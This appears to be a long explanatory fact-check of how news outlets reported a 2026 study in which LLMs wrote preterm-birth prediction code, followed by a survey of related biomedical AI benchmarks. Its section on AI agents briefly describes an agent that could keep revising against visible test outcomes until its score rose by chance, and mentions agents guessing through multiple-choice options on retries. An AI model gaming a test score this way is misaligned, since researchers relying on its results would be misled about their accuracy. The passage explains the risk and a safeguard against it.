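Several articles describe the study as an experiment in which researchers gave people and AI the same task and compared their results. SciTechDaily wrote that some teams "relied on human expertise alone" while others worked with AI. Digital Journal reported that the researchers had "assigned identical tasks to different groups". B2B News described the AI-assisted models as competing with models by investigators at UCSF and Wayne State University.

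The researchers compared the LLMs with the scores of human teams in earlier contests, which opened in 2019, 2022 and 2024. There was no head-to-head contest between the LLMs and the teams, whose members came from around the world. B2B News named UCSF and Wayne State researchers as the opponents, probably because researchers at those institutions had led the earlier contests and people at the same institutions later ran the AI study.

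The confusion started in the version of the release sent to journalists, in which "teams of scientists and scientists paired with AI" received the same task. Readers could easily take this to mean several groups on each side. UCSF's own page has "a team of scientists paired with AI", which is more accurate because there was only one AI project.

The mistake matters little for accuracy, because a program can be compared with an earlier competitor as long as both make predictions for the same held-back samples. It matters more for speed, because Sarwal and colleagues know how long the contests were open but not how many hours any human team spent writing code. ScienceBlog mixed up the two. It opened by saying that experienced analysts took months to write the code by hand, but a later paragraph put the work at "hours to days" within a three-month contest.

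### Did four AI tools do as well as the contest teams?

Gadye wrote that only four of the eight tools produced models that "performed as well as" the DREAM teams' models. SciTechDaily and Digital Journal repeated the claim with small changes. The claim goes beyond the paper in two ways.

First, the comparison with the median team used the best LLM on each task, not all four. According to Sarwal and colleagues' scoring table, Gemini wrote working programs only for the two bacterial tasks. It failed both gestational-age tasks in both languages, so it cannot have matched any human team on them. In Python, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 completed only the placental task. Sarwal and colleagues counted an LLM as successful if it completed at least one task, which is a much lower standard than performing as well as the human teams on all of them.

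Second, the AI matched the median human team in the paper, the one in the middle of the ranking, but the release omits the word "median". This makes the claim sound much stronger, especially for early preterm birth, where the top team was far ahead of the median. ZeroHedge and ScienceBlog both specified the median, and ScienceBlog added that the LLMs "couldn't touch the best performers" on three tasks.

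The other half of the claim, that four tools failed completely, is correct. ZeroHedge explained the failures better than most, with examples such as calls to software packages that don't exist. No article identified the LLMs that failed, though Live Science listed all the ones tested. The four that produced no working program were Llama 3.2, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 Coder and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. These appear to be the small models that the researchers ran on their own computer. All four larger models wrote at least some working code.

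*AI Chatbots Matched Expert Data Teams on Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), a rewritten version of the release, concludes from the four failures that "current AI tools remain inconsistent" for technical data work. The study supports a narrower conclusion about small models from 2024 and early 2025, each given one try. The large models were also inconsistent, but they were a generation old by the time the article appeared. The article therefore probably understated what newer AI could do, although many others overstated what the AI had achieved in the study.

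### Was there "no human input"?

The phrase "no human input" comes from Gadye's account of how the researchers instructed the AI tools to build their algorithms. Two sentences later, Gadye wrote that people had "carefully phrased" the prompts so that the AI would approach the data as the contest teams had. These statements are hard to reconcile unless "no human input" means that nobody helped the AI after sending the prompt.

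In that sense, the claim is nearly right. The researchers did not correct the analysis code, suggest a better method or send back error messages. They changed only how the code installed packages and saved predictions, and those edits would not have fixed a bug in the analysis.

Before the LLMs were prompted, people had chosen the questions, prepared the data and decided how to score the results. Sirota told Live Science that the data had started "in good shape", in tables that AI could easily read. ScienceBlog also noted that the data were all in tables, and cautioned that nobody yet knows how the LLMs would handle unstructured clinical notes.

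SciTechDaily's "without human coding support" and Digital Journal's "without direct human coding" describe the experiment more accurately than the original wording does. ZeroHedge wrote that the AI had "no special hints", which is debatable, and "just one shot", which is correct.

ZeroHedge and ScienceBlog praised the successful LLMs for not letting information from the test set leak into training. ScienceBlog suggested this reflected the quality of the text the LLMs had learned from. A simpler explanation is that the prompts told the LLMs which samples were for training and which were for testing. ZeroHedge listed "splitting training and test sets properly" among the strengths of LLMs, but in this study people chose the split.

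### Six months against nearly two years

The figures repeated most in the coverage are about how long the work took. According to Gadye, most groups in the microbiome contest finished within its three months, but compiling and publishing the results took nearly two years. The AI project took six months "from inception to submission of a paper".

The contest figure covers the time up to publication, while the AI figure stops when the researchers submitted their paper to a journal. The AI figure therefore leaves out peer review, revision and production, which AI did not do. The AI study appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in the journal seven months later.

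A fairer comparison uses the same milestones for both projects. The table's start date for the AI study is an estimate. Two of the study's LLMs, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, came out in January 2025, six months before the preprint. The figure of three months to results comes from Live Science.

| Milestone | Microbiome contest | AI study |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2022, when the contest opened | About January 2025 |
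| Results | Submissions closed in September 2022 | About three months after the start |
| Manuscript online | March 2023 | July 2025 |
| Journal publication | December 2023 | February 2026 |
| Start to manuscript online | 8 months | About 6 months |
| Start to publication | 17 months | About 13 months |

By these dates, the AI study was faster by a few months, not a year and a half. The contest's organizers published their paper 15 months after submissions closed. "Nearly two years" would fit if it included the preparations before the contest opened.

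Counting the preparations as part of the contest would be reasonable, since merging nine studies was a large job, but the AI study also depended on them. Its researchers started with the merged data, the test sets and the human scores. They could not have finished the project in six months if they had needed to produce these themselves.

The other two contests show how much the time from opening to publication can vary for reasons unrelated to AI. The blood contest opened in May 2019, and Wayne State University announced its published results just over two years later, on June 15, 2021. The placental contest opened in June 2024, and its paper was out by the end of 2025.

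Using AI to write the code might have saved about two weeks of work on the analysis, and perhaps more for a beginner. Gadye estimated that an experienced programmer would need between a few hours and a few days to write code that an LLM wrote in minutes. The study had four prediction tasks, so at three days each, a person would have spent 12 days writing one program per task. The researchers collected 48 programs only because they wanted to compare eight LLMs in two languages. The rest of the time saved probably came from not having to run an international contest, with its registration, submissions, scoring and verification of the winners.

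The microbiome contest took longer than using LLMs, but it gave more reassurance about the findings. In its article on the contest, UCSF reported Tomiko Oskotsky's view that several strong models, developed independently, made the team more confident that vaginal bacteria could help identify risky pregnancies. Sarwal and colleagues found that, on each bacterial task, the three highest-scoring LLM-written models made identical predictions, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond that of a single model. ScienceBlog and ZeroHedge both reported the authors' concern that AI tools may lead researchers to use the same methods.

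The time comparison became less accurate as news outlets retold it. *AI Chatbots Matched Expert Data Teams on Preterm Birth Prediction* reported that the AI project "completed the equivalent work" and compressed a "two-year analysis cycle" into six months. Live Science wrote that the same process had taken the contest teams years. The teams had built their models in about ten weeks, and the organizers did most of the following year's work on the paper. ScienceBlog avoided the problem by reporting the six months without comparing them to the two years.

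"Orders of magnitude faster" is a fair description of the code writing, which took two minutes instead of several hours, a factor of more than 100. It does not describe the whole analysis, because the placental programs still ran for hours. The University Network (TUN) applied the coding speed to the whole prediction in its headline, *AI Chatbots Help Predict Preterm Birth From Big Data in Minutes*. ZeroHedge was more careful, explaining that the study compared AI-written code with human-written code, "not humans manually processing the data".

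### Did two beginners replace a large team?

Reuben Sarwal, the master's student, and Victor Tarca, the high school student, appear in nearly every article. Gadye wrote that "even a junior research duo" had made viable models with AI, and that the tools "didn't require a village of experts". A photo caption on UCSF's page describes this as work that "typically requires a much larger team".

The paper has 12 authors, including the senior researchers who designed the study and already knew the data from the contests. Sarwal and colleagues credit seven people with writing the first draft and five with supervision. At least one of the two authors who reviewed the programs' output knew R well enough to contribute packages to it.

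The students' contribution was still substantial. Sarwal is the first author and Victor Tarca the second, positions that usually go to the people who did most of the work. Sirota told Live Science that seeing how effective junior scientists could be "truly inspired and amazed me". AI plausibly let them do more than they could have done alone.

The study showed that two capable students, using AI under close expert supervision, could complete this kind of project. It was not designed to measure how much AI helps beginners. It had no group of beginners who worked without AI, and no second group with AI to show whether these two students were typical. It also did not report how long the students would have needed to write the code themselves.

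The "village" in the comparison is also misleading. More than 100 groups took part in the microbiome contest because the organizers wanted many independent attempts, and each group built its own model. A single analysis therefore took only one team, and the AI study does not report how large the teams were.

Some later articles wrongly described the two students as one of several AI-assisted teams. B2B News introduced them as "one example". The European Animal Research Association, which promotes public understanding of animal research, wrote in *AI chatbots aid pregnancy big data analysis* (2026) that "different teams of researchers" had used chatbots, and presented the students as one of those teams. Success by several teams using AI would have been much stronger evidence than success by one.

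### Errors introduced in retelling

The European Animal Research Association's article also misattributes the remark about researchers with a limited background in data science to "Victor Tarca, co-author of the study from Huron High School". In the release, the speaker is Adi Tarca, the Wayne State professor. The mix-up probably happened because the two share a surname. It makes a senior data scientist's judgment about the field read as a student's account of his own experience.

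*AI Chatbots Matched Expert Data Teams on Preterm Birth Prediction* gets the main result backwards. It reports that placental dating was the AI's hardest task and the one on which it fell furthest short of the human teams, and that it did better on the bacterial and blood tasks. Placental dating was actually the only task on which the AI beat a top team. The release does not rank the tasks, so the ranking must have come from somewhere else. The article also attributes a detailed list of AI's limits to Adi Tarca, including that it did not design the study or collect the data. The points are sensible, but Tarca's only statement in the release is about researchers no longer needing wide collaborations or long hours of debugging.

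EnTech Online's *AI Chatbots Beat Human Teams in Medical Data Analysis*, written for teenagers interested in science careers, is the least faithful to the paper. It cites the study as "Zhang et al., 2026", although none of the paper's 12 authors is named Zhang and the reference at the end of the article lists them correctly. It describes the data as patient records, symptoms and treatment histories, and reports that the chatbots identified possible diagnoses and suggested treatments. The LLMs in the study instead wrote programs to analyze tables of molecular and bacterial measurements.

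A smaller addition in Digital Journal could also mislead readers. To explain why the researchers had turned to a contest, Sandle gave "all pregnancy details across a period of time for the entire U.S." as an example of the kind of dataset involved, but the microbiome training data came from 1,268 women in nine studies. Shortly before discussing the dataset's size, the release mentions that 1,000 babies are born too soon in the United States each day, and Sandle may have connected the two.

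The more careful articles also contained errors. Live Science credited o3-mini, which it described as the best performer, with beating the top human team on the placental task. o3-mini-high did have the highest overall score, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 wrote the programs that beat that team.

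## What did the authors say AI could change in research on large health datasets?

The authors expect AI to shorten the programming stage of health research and open it to people who can't code. Their study supports this only for writing code from a detailed prompt for data that are already in order. They did not test their other hopes, such as AI that cleans data or improves its own models. They also warn that researchers who rely on the same few AI tools may end up with the same model.

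| Who | Where | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Marina Sirota | Press release | AI could relieve a major bottleneck, the building of analysis pipelines |
| Marina Sirota | Interview | AI makes junior scientists more effective and could also speed up data cleaning |
| Adi Tarca | Press release | Researchers with little data science training will less often need wide collaborations or hours of debugging |
| Tomiko Oskotsky | Press release | This kind of work is possible only with open data sharing |
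| The 12 authors | Paper | LLMs could open modeling to more researchers and make code more standard and reproducible; AI agents could later refine their own models |

### Building pipelines and cleaning data

An analysis pipeline is the code that loads and prepares data, fits and tests a model, and reports the result. In Gadye's release, Sirota called building pipelines "one of the biggest bottlenecks in data science". The study showed that an LLM can write a short pipeline within two minutes, but it did not measure how much of a research project is spent writing pipelines.

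The contest's organizers had already done much of the hard work on the bacterial data when they merged nine studies. Golob and colleagues went back to the raw data and placed the sequences on a shared family tree of bacteria, which let them compare microbes across studies. March of Dimes (2025), the charity that funds the UCSF group, calls the resulting dataset "AI-ready" and credits MaLiAmPi, a tool Jonathan Golob developed. The dataset is one of ten chosen for a US National Science Foundation pilot program for AI research. It is part of a larger database, run by the UCSF group, with more than 46,000 samples from 79 studies.

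Sirota told Live Science that generative AI could also speed up data cleaning and normalization. Normalization means adjusting measurements so that samples from different laboratories or machines are comparable. The study offers little support for this, because most of its data were already in tidy tables. The blood task came closest to real data preparation, and only three of the eight LLMs completed it, all using R.

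Newer LLMs may do much better, but mistakes in data cleaning are harder to notice than crashes. Suppose one hospital supplied most of the preterm births in a dataset, and its equipment gave slightly higher readings than other hospitals' did. A program that didn't correct for this would still run, but its model would learn to recognize the hospital. The model's score would look good until someone tested it on data from elsewhere.

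Sarwal and colleagues are more cautious in the paper than Sirota was in the interview. They warn that the same LLMs may do worse on other conditions, on data not in tables, and on more complex models. They call for tests with missing data and several observations per patient, both routine in hospital records, and with outcomes that have more than two categories.

They also expect AI to extract useful information from doctors' notes and medical images, which researchers could then combine with omics data. Their examples are NYUTron, a language model trained on health records, and RETFound, a model trained on images of the retina. Both make predictions directly from patient data. The 2026 study tested only code writing, so it is not evidence for this second use of AI.

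### Researchers who can't code

Whether Tarca is right about smaller collaborations depends on what the collaborators contribute. The LLMs generated the code, but people who knew the data wrote the prompts, which Gadye describes as "short but highly specialized". A doctor who has never built a prediction model might not know to ask for a held-back test set. Sarwal and colleagues likewise conclude that LLMs can generate code quickly when they get "precise prompts about data structure, variables, and outcomes".

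The study also can't show how many hours of debugging AI would save, because the researchers never tried to fix a broken program. Success rates varied so widely that a beginner's experience would have depended heavily on which tool they chose.

It is harder to know whether to trust a program's results than to get it to run. In the study, experts reviewed the output. A beginner working alone could get an AUROC of 0.57 from a program that ran without errors and not realize that the model did little better than guessing.

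Oskotsky's statement that the work depends on "pooling the experiences of many women and the expertise of many researchers" seems to conflict with Tarca's. They were probably thinking of different stages of the research, since AI might let a smaller group analyze data that a large one had collected.

Of the claims in the release, Oskotsky's has the best support, since all four tasks relied on data that other researchers gathered and shared. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) make a similar argument for medicine as a whole in *Public Data for Health*. They announced more than $125 million in OpenAI Foundation grants for public scientific datasets, and they expect many of the remaining breakthroughs against disease to need new data as well as better AI. Contests do need some temporary secrecy, though, and the comparison with human teams was possible only because the organizers withheld the test outcomes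 until the teams finished.

### Standard code and repeatable results

In a crowdsourced contest, each team prepares the data and writes code in its own way, which makes the results hard to check and compare. Sarwal and colleagues hope that LLMs will reduce this variation by producing standard code and handling data consistently. They published all 48 programs from the study, the repeat trials and the error messages, so anyone can rerun the code.

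Rerunning a prompt is less reliable than rerunning code, because an LLM's answers vary. Sarwal and colleagues therefore caution that a single answer is not enough to judge what an LLM can do. They add that the smaller LLMs, which all failed, might have succeeded with more attempts and different settings. Researchers who want others to be able to check a result need to keep the code as well as the prompt.

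### When several LLMs produce the same model

Sarwal and colleagues worry that LLMs "may converge on a narrow set of model architectures or analytic approaches". A mediocre method could then become entrenched because every tool suggests it.

In their example, the blood task, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini-high each wrote a working R program that estimated gestational age with an RMSE of 5.4 weeks. Prediction models with the same RMSE can still differ, because one may be wrong about early pregnancies and another about late ones. According to the paper's description of its plots, the GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 programs made identical predictions, but the description doesn't include o3-mini-high in that match. The three programs therefore seem to have produced two different models that happened to be about equally accurate.

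GPT-4o's and DeepSeek R1's predictions were also identical on the placental task, so the two LLMs beat the top human team with the same model. Sarwal and colleagues describe the programs as different versions of ridge regression, but different code can easily give the same predictions. For a given dataset and penalty strength λ, ridge regression has exactly one best set of weights. Any two correct programs that prepare the data the same way and use the same λ will find it.

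If contestants submit identical models, the organizers get ties in the ranking and learn less about which approaches work. They also lose the benefit of combining models. Averaging several predictions often reduces the error, because one model's mistakes partly cancel another's. If n models have the same typical error σ, no consistent bias, and errors with correlation ρ between each pair, the typical error of their average is:

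σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

A correlation of 0 means that the models' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. Take three models that each have an error of 5.4 weeks:

| Correlation between errors | Error of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 weeks |
| 0.5 | 4.4 weeks |
| 1 (identical models) | 5.4 weeks |

Real models trained on the same blood samples would never match the first row, since they make many of the same mistakes. Averaging has no benefit when the models are identical, but it would help somewhat if they were even moderately different.

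A contest could also miss an unusually good idea. On early preterm birth, both the median team and the best LLM did little better than guessing, but the winning team was far ahead. If every team had submitted the LLMs' model, the organizers might have concluded that vaginal bacteria say almost nothing about very early births. (The LLMs also had less data than the teams, so the method was only part of the difference.)

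The study shows that convergence can happen but not how common it would be. Every LLM received the same instructions for each dataset and language, but contestants would write their own prompts and correct the results. The variation in o3-mini-high's repeated answers suggests that the same tool won't always produce the same model. Standard code is an advantage for loading data and calculating scores, because there is usually a right way to do both. Contests need variety mainly in how teams choose and combine the measurements and in what kind of model they fit.

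### AI agents that refine their own models

Sarwal and colleagues say AI agents should be studied next. An agent runs its code, reads the result and revises its work, so it could fix many of the simple errors that stopped programs in the 2026 study. The authors expect agents to improve models by revising them repeatedly, but caution that this will require careful control of data access and computing resources.

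Repeated revision can also make a model look better than it is. The programs in the study had access to the test outcomes, and an agent with that access could keep changing its model until the test score rose. Some of that rise would be due to luck.

If an agent tried 20 unrelated models with no real ability to predict preterm birth, some would still score well by chance. With 60 preterm and 88 term births in the test set, each model's AUROC would typically fall about 0.05 above or below 0.5. The best of the 20 would score about 0.59 on average, higher than the best LLM-written model's 0.57. To keep this selection from inflating the test score, researchers can have the agent compare models on part of the training data and withhold the test outcomes until it has finished.

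### What privacy rules allow

The LLMs in the study did not need to see patient data, because the researchers described the files and where to find them, then ran the code the LLMs wrote on their own machine. The same approach could work for confidential data as long as the prompt contains nothing about individual patients. An agent on an outside company's servers is riskier, because the results it reads may include patient records. Someone who pastes an error message into a chatbot might also include a few lines of patient data by accident.

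In the United States, the rules depend on the kind of data and who holds them. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main law for identifiable patient records. A hospital generally needs a contract called a business associate agreement before an outside AI company can handle these records on its behalf. HIPAA's limits no longer apply once the hospital has de-identified the data, either by removing 18 kinds of identifiers or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying someone is very small.

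Genomic data are harder to make anonymous because a person's DNA is itself distinctive. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps much of the human genomic data it funds under controlled access, so researchers must apply to use them and agree not to pass them on. NIH's notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 28, 2025) states that entering these data into public generative AI tools violates that agreement.

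The notice also covers AI models that researchers train on the data, since a trained model may reveal some of that data. Approved researchers may develop such models if NIH approves the use, but they may share them only with collaborators who also have approval. They must delete the models when the project closes, unless they renew it. NIH described these limits as temporary. Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked for advice on preventing leaks without discouraging innovation.

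In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a broader change that would require controlled access for more kinds of human data, including transcriptomic and epigenomic data. The blood and placental tasks used these kinds of data. Researchers could still share such data openly if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk to be very low, or if a federal law or international agreement allowed it. Data that were already public could stay open, although their holders should assess the risk. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, describes the proposal as still under consideration.

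If NIH adopts the policy, the contest datasets could stay open, but researchers might have to apply for access to similar new ones. A student could then no longer just ask an LLM for a program that downloads the data, as in the blood task. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for people who work with health data, asked for a more flexible policy in its comments on the draft. It wants rules based on risk rather than on fixed types of data, and explicit support for AI development inside controlled-access systems (AMIA, 2026).

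Research institutions may add their own restrictions. For example, Berkeley Lab's *Generative AI Tools in Research* bars staff from submitting sensitive, proprietary or unpublished data to generative AI tools.

### Local and hosted models

Researchers can avoid sending data to an outside company by running an LLM on their own computers. Sarwal and colleagues see privacy and control as the main advantages of local models, but hosted models did far better in their study. None of the local models, which they ran on a Windows computer with 192 gigabytes of memory, produced a working program. This is more likely because the models were smaller than because they ran locally. DeepSeek R1, which the researchers used over the internet, is also free to download, but the full version needs much more powerful hardware than most laboratories have.

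By May 2026, small local models had become much more capable. In *Evaluating open LLMs for agentic analysis orchestration in a typical biomedical lab*, Nekrutenko (2026) tested six new ones on variant calling, the routine task of finding where a sample's DNA differs from a reference sequence. The local models had to carry out plans written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, a large hosted model. One local model, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, was as accurate as the leading hosted model on every plan. It also matched Opus in all 36 combinations of a test with deliberately introduced errors. The model could run on a computer costing less than $2,000.

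This suggests a practical way to work with confidential data, in which a hosted model could write the plan from a description of the files and a local model could handle the data. It would also save money. Sarwal and colleagues list the cost of advanced LLMs as a challenge, and Nekrutenko identifies the charge for each call to a leading model as the main obstacle to using agents for routine analysis. However, variant calling follows a well-established procedure, so Nekrutenko's result doesn't show that a small model could choose a good way to predict preterm birth.

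Running a model locally still requires security. COGR (2024), an association of US research institutions, described NIH's new security requirements for researchers who use controlled-access genomic data. The requirements took effect in January 2025 and also apply to a university's own computers.

Some institutions offer a third option, a chatbot hosted on their own network. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Generative AI Resources Available to NIH Researchers*, NIH has a version of ChatGPT called CHIRP for its own scientists. They may use it with unpublished work and de-identified clinical data, but not with information that identifies a person.

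### ChatPTB and the authors' later work

The UCSF group and Peraton, a technology company, have also built ChatPTB (ChatPreTermBirth), an AI tool for searching the scientific literature. March of Dimes (2025) announced it in September 2025, after a quiet test launch that summer. A user can ask, for instance, which vaginal bacteria are most beneficial, and the tool answers and lists the papers it used. Live Science reported that it reduces hours of reading to seconds.

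ChatPTB uses ChatGPT, but March of Dimes describes it as "trained only on scientific papers" that the charity funded. Since ChatGPT was trained on a vast range of text, this probably means ChatPTB looks up its answers in those papers. Sirota said the group hopes ChatPTB will be more accurate than ChatGPT, but the announcement includes no test results. Using only those papers makes answers easier to check but leaves out most research on preterm birth, so answers to general questions about risk factors may be incomplete.

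Sirota has since made a more cautious statement, telling Live Science in April 2026 that the opportunity was "tremendous" but that scientists must not forget what they know about the scientific process. Gustavo Stolovitzky, a co-author who founded the DREAM contests, has returned to a larger project, leading another DREAM contest, this one on predicting disease risk from genetic variants. In NYU Langone's announcement of the winners, he said the organizers' job was to make sure such tools are "accurate, fair, and trustworthy before they guide care".

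*Single-cell–level digital twins for preterm birth prevention strategies* (Einhaus, Neidlinger and colleagues, October 2026) is about computer models for testing ways to prevent preterm birth. Oskotsky and Sirota are among its 31 authors, so at least some of this group's research still involves large collaborations.

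## Do other experiments find that AI can analyze biomedical data?

Other experiments also find that LLMs can build competitive prediction models when there is one clear score to improve. The results get better when the LLM can revise its code, which the 2026 study did not allow. Long analyses with many connected steps are much harder for them. In one of the most demanding tests of 2026, the best AI agent reproduced about half of the published results. In several experiments, code that ran without errors produced wrong answers.

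### Students using chatbots on Kaggle

*Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges* (Ma and Ji, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the 2026 study. For a final project, 33 graduate students at Duke University's medical school each had to use OpenAI's o1 or o3 to enter six contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete on prediction problems. To imitate users who can't program, Ma and Ji allowed only ordinary language in the prompts. Students also had to turn off web search so that the LLM couldn't look up other people's solutions. Ma and Ji then ran the students' final programs, submitted the predictions to Kaggle and compared the scores with those of the human entrants.

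All six contests used small, simple tables. Four were about human health: obesity, smoking, cirrhosis and mental health. The other two were about poisonous mushrooms and abalone, a type of sea snail, so "biomedical" describes the contests only loosely.

About 95% of the students' submissions worked, compared with a third of the attempts in the 2026 study. The LLMs and the tasks were different, but an important reason for the higher success rate is that students could paste an error message into the chat and ask for a correction, which was their most common strategy.

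Most of the LLM-written programs ranked between the 25th and 75th percentiles of human entrants. The best human scores were very close together, so a tiny gain in accuracy could move an entry up many places. Many of the LLM-written programs were therefore nearly as accurate as the top human entries, despite ranking in the middle.

Ma and Ji compared four prompting strategies, and only one was associated with significantly better ranks. In this strategy, which they call self-refinement, the user asks the LLM to improve its own answer without telling it how. About half of the chats used it. The students who did so may simply have worked harder, so Ma and Ji tested the strategy separately on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. After each LLM wrote a program, they sent one more message: "The performance is not good enough. Further improve your answer." The second program beat the first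 in nearly 90% of cases. Another random attempt would have beaten the first only about half the time.

Ma and Ji suggest that such a vague request works better than specific advice because it leaves the LLM free to consider more types of model and better settings. An error message only helps get a program running, and naming a method adds little if the LLM already knows it. The first program is also often a plain one that works but could be improved. The follow-up message contained no score, so the LLMs improved their programs without learning how well the first ones had done.

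The same approach was less successful on harder problems. Ma and Ji tested o3 on six more contests, including finding blood vessels in 3D scans, classifying brain signals and predicting the shape of RNA molecules. Even with self-refinement, it beat only about 20% of human entrants. These contests offered cash prizes and probably attracted stronger competitors, which explains part of the drop in rank. But in several of them, o3's score was also far below the best human score.

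The experiment had no group of students working without an LLM, so it can't show how much the LLM helped. The students were also taking a data science course, and their grades depended on their Kaggle ranks. A busy doctor with no such training might get worse results.

### Planning before writing code

Wang, Danek and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Biomedical Research?*, tested LLMs on individual steps of real research. They turned the analyses from 39 published studies with data in cBioPortal, a cancer research database, into 293 coding tasks, 128 in Python and 165 in R. One task might be to merge patient records with a table of gene mutations, and another to plot how long two groups of patients survived. A program counted as correct only if it passed every automatic check, such as whether it found the right number of patients.

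The researchers tested six LLMs from 2024, including GPT-4o. On their first attempts in Python, most solved 40% to 80% of easy tasks, 15% to 40% of medium ones and 5% to 15% of hard ones.

When experts wrote out the steps of the analysis for the LLMs, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 56.6%. Letting the LLMs see the results of running their code and try again raised accuracy from 34.3% to 45.5%. However, the LLMs also saw the results of the automatic checks. A researcher with a new question has no such checks, because nobody knows the right answer yet.

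A later version of the study appeared in Nature Biomedical Engineering in January 2026. According to Live Science, accuracy was below 40% when LLMs devised their own workflows. It rose to 74% when the AI wrote a step-by-step plan and a researcher reviewed it before coding began. A plan in plain language shows which patients the analysis will include and which groups it will compare, so a doctor who can't read code can catch a mistake.

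The project's website, BioDSA's *DSWizard*, gives somewhat different figures. Its agent solved 90% of 30 easy tasks, 76% of 38 medium ones and either 48% or 55% of 60 hard ones (the page gives both numbers). The average over all 128 tasks is therefore 66% to 69%, so the 74% probably comes from a different set of tasks or a different way of averaging. The website also describes an agent that writes and checks its own plan, and doesn't mention a human reviewer, so some of the improvement may come from planning itself rather than the review.

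In the preprint, Wang and colleagues also had five medical researchers work on the tasks with an LLM. About 80% of the code they submitted came from the LLM. They relied on it heavily, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much time they saved.

### Searching through hundreds of programs

A team at Google automated the process of revising code. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which combines an LLM with a method called tree search. According to Harvard SEAS's *AI System Automates Coding for Scientific Research*, the work has since appeared in Nature. ERA handles what the researchers call scorable tasks, in which a computer can measure how well each program does. It works as follows:

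1. A researcher supplies a description of the problem, the data and a way to score programs. They can also add ideas, such as a summary of a published method.
2. The LLM writes a program, and ERA runs and scores it.
3. ERA chooses one of the programs written so far.
4. The LLM receives that program and its score, and writes a new version.
5. ERA runs and scores the new version, adds it to the tree as a branch of the old one, and goes back to step 3.
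6. When the search ends, ERA returns the program with the best score.

The choice in step 3 is what makes this a search. If ERA always revised the best program, it could spend hundreds of rounds on an approach that had stopped improving. It instead picks the program with the highest value of:

R + c × (1/n) × √N / (1 + v)

R is the program's rank among the n programs written so far, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each program's v is 1 plus the number of later programs that descend from it, and N is the sum of all the v's. The constant c controls how much ERA explores, and the researchers set it to 1.

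Suppose there are 101 programs and N is 400. The best program has R = 1 and v = 30, so its value is 1 + (20/101)/31, or about 1.01. The second-best has R = 0.99, but ERA has never revised it, so v = 1 and its value is 0.99 + (20/101)/2, or about 1.09. ERA therefore revises the second-best program next. ERA rarely revises weak programs because their rank is too low.

One of the biomedical tests involved gene activity in single cells. When researchers combine data from several laboratories, differences in equipment and procedure can look like differences between cells. A program has to remove these technical differences without erasing the biological ones. ERA developed its programs on one dataset, and the researchers then scored them on six others from a public benchmark, with more than 1.7 million cells. Of 87 approaches, 40 outperformed every published method on the benchmark's leaderboard.

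The best program scored 14% higher than the best published method. It combined two existing techniques, one that corrects overall differences between laboratories and another that links similar cells across them. The combination first appeared on attempt 429, and most researchers working by hand would make far fewer attempts than that.

ERA also forecast US hospital admissions for COVID-19 in the 2024–25 season. Its average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the official forecast, which combines many expert teams' predictions. The researchers made these forecasts after the fact, using only data from before each forecast date to choose the model. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who has built such models, warns that forecasts that look strong on past data have often failed in real time, partly because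 hospitals and states later correct their figures. The author finds the single-cell results more convincing.

ERA does well partly because of how it searches, not only because it makes many attempts. Aygün and colleagues compared a search of 128 programs with the best of 1,000 independent attempts, using five LLMs on two tasks. The search won nine of the ten comparisons. Two of the wins, both with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the one loss, with GPT-5 on the single-cell task, were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers expect search to matter less on easier tasks as LLMs improve.

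ERA still depends on a person to decide what counts as a good program. In the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the paper, one reviewer pointed out that users must design the score themselves, with little guidance from the paper. The reviewer also noted that five of the six tasks were prediction problems, which test engineering more than scientific discovery.

### Tasks with a score and open-ended analysis

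In the DREAM contests, on Kaggle and in the tests of ERA, someone had already turned a scientific question into a number to improve. Much health research doesn't start with such a number. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a drug delays preterm labor. An analyst must decide which patients to include, when to start counting the days and which differences between patients to adjust for. Each combination gives a plausible answer, and there is no test set to show which is right.

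AI agents can take on more of this work than a chatbot given a single prompt, because they can inspect the data before choosing a method and correct their own code. One agent, Biomni, can search the literature, write and run code, and carry out a multi-step analysis from a plain-language request, according to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026). Technology Networks' *AI Co-Scientist Created To Accelerate Biomedical Research* reports that more than 10,000 laboratories use a prototype.

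*Agentomics*, from July 2026, describes an agent that builds prediction models from biomedical data, which is similar to the DREAM tasks. But much of the recent testing covers longer analyses.

In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the raw data and research questions from 20 published studies, along with instructions on which methods to use. The agents had to recreate 138 results, such as tables showing which genes were more active in diseased tissue. A result passed if it was close enough to the published one to preserve its main biological meaning. The researchers set the threshold for this with help from experts. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 13 LLMs tested, with 48% of its results passing.

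These tasks are far larger than those in the 2026 study. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and 695 rounds of work, and cost $43. Some of the best LLMs were among the cheaper ones. Agents did worst with very large datasets, averaging 10% on studies with over 100 gigabytes of raw data. They also did worse on results that required three or more steps of analysis. Some failures were less serious than a wrong finding. For example, Claude Opus 5 lost points on three studies because it saved some results in the wrong format.

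*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) imitates a researcher who delegates an analysis one request at a time. Its 97 tasks contain 662 requests, many of which depend on earlier answers. Agents lost points from the second request onward, and scored lower on requests that built on their own earlier work. Letting agents retry after learning that an answer was wrong raised their average scores by 0.09 to 0.13. Some of this gain may have come from guessing, since agents tended to try one option after another on multiple-choice questions.

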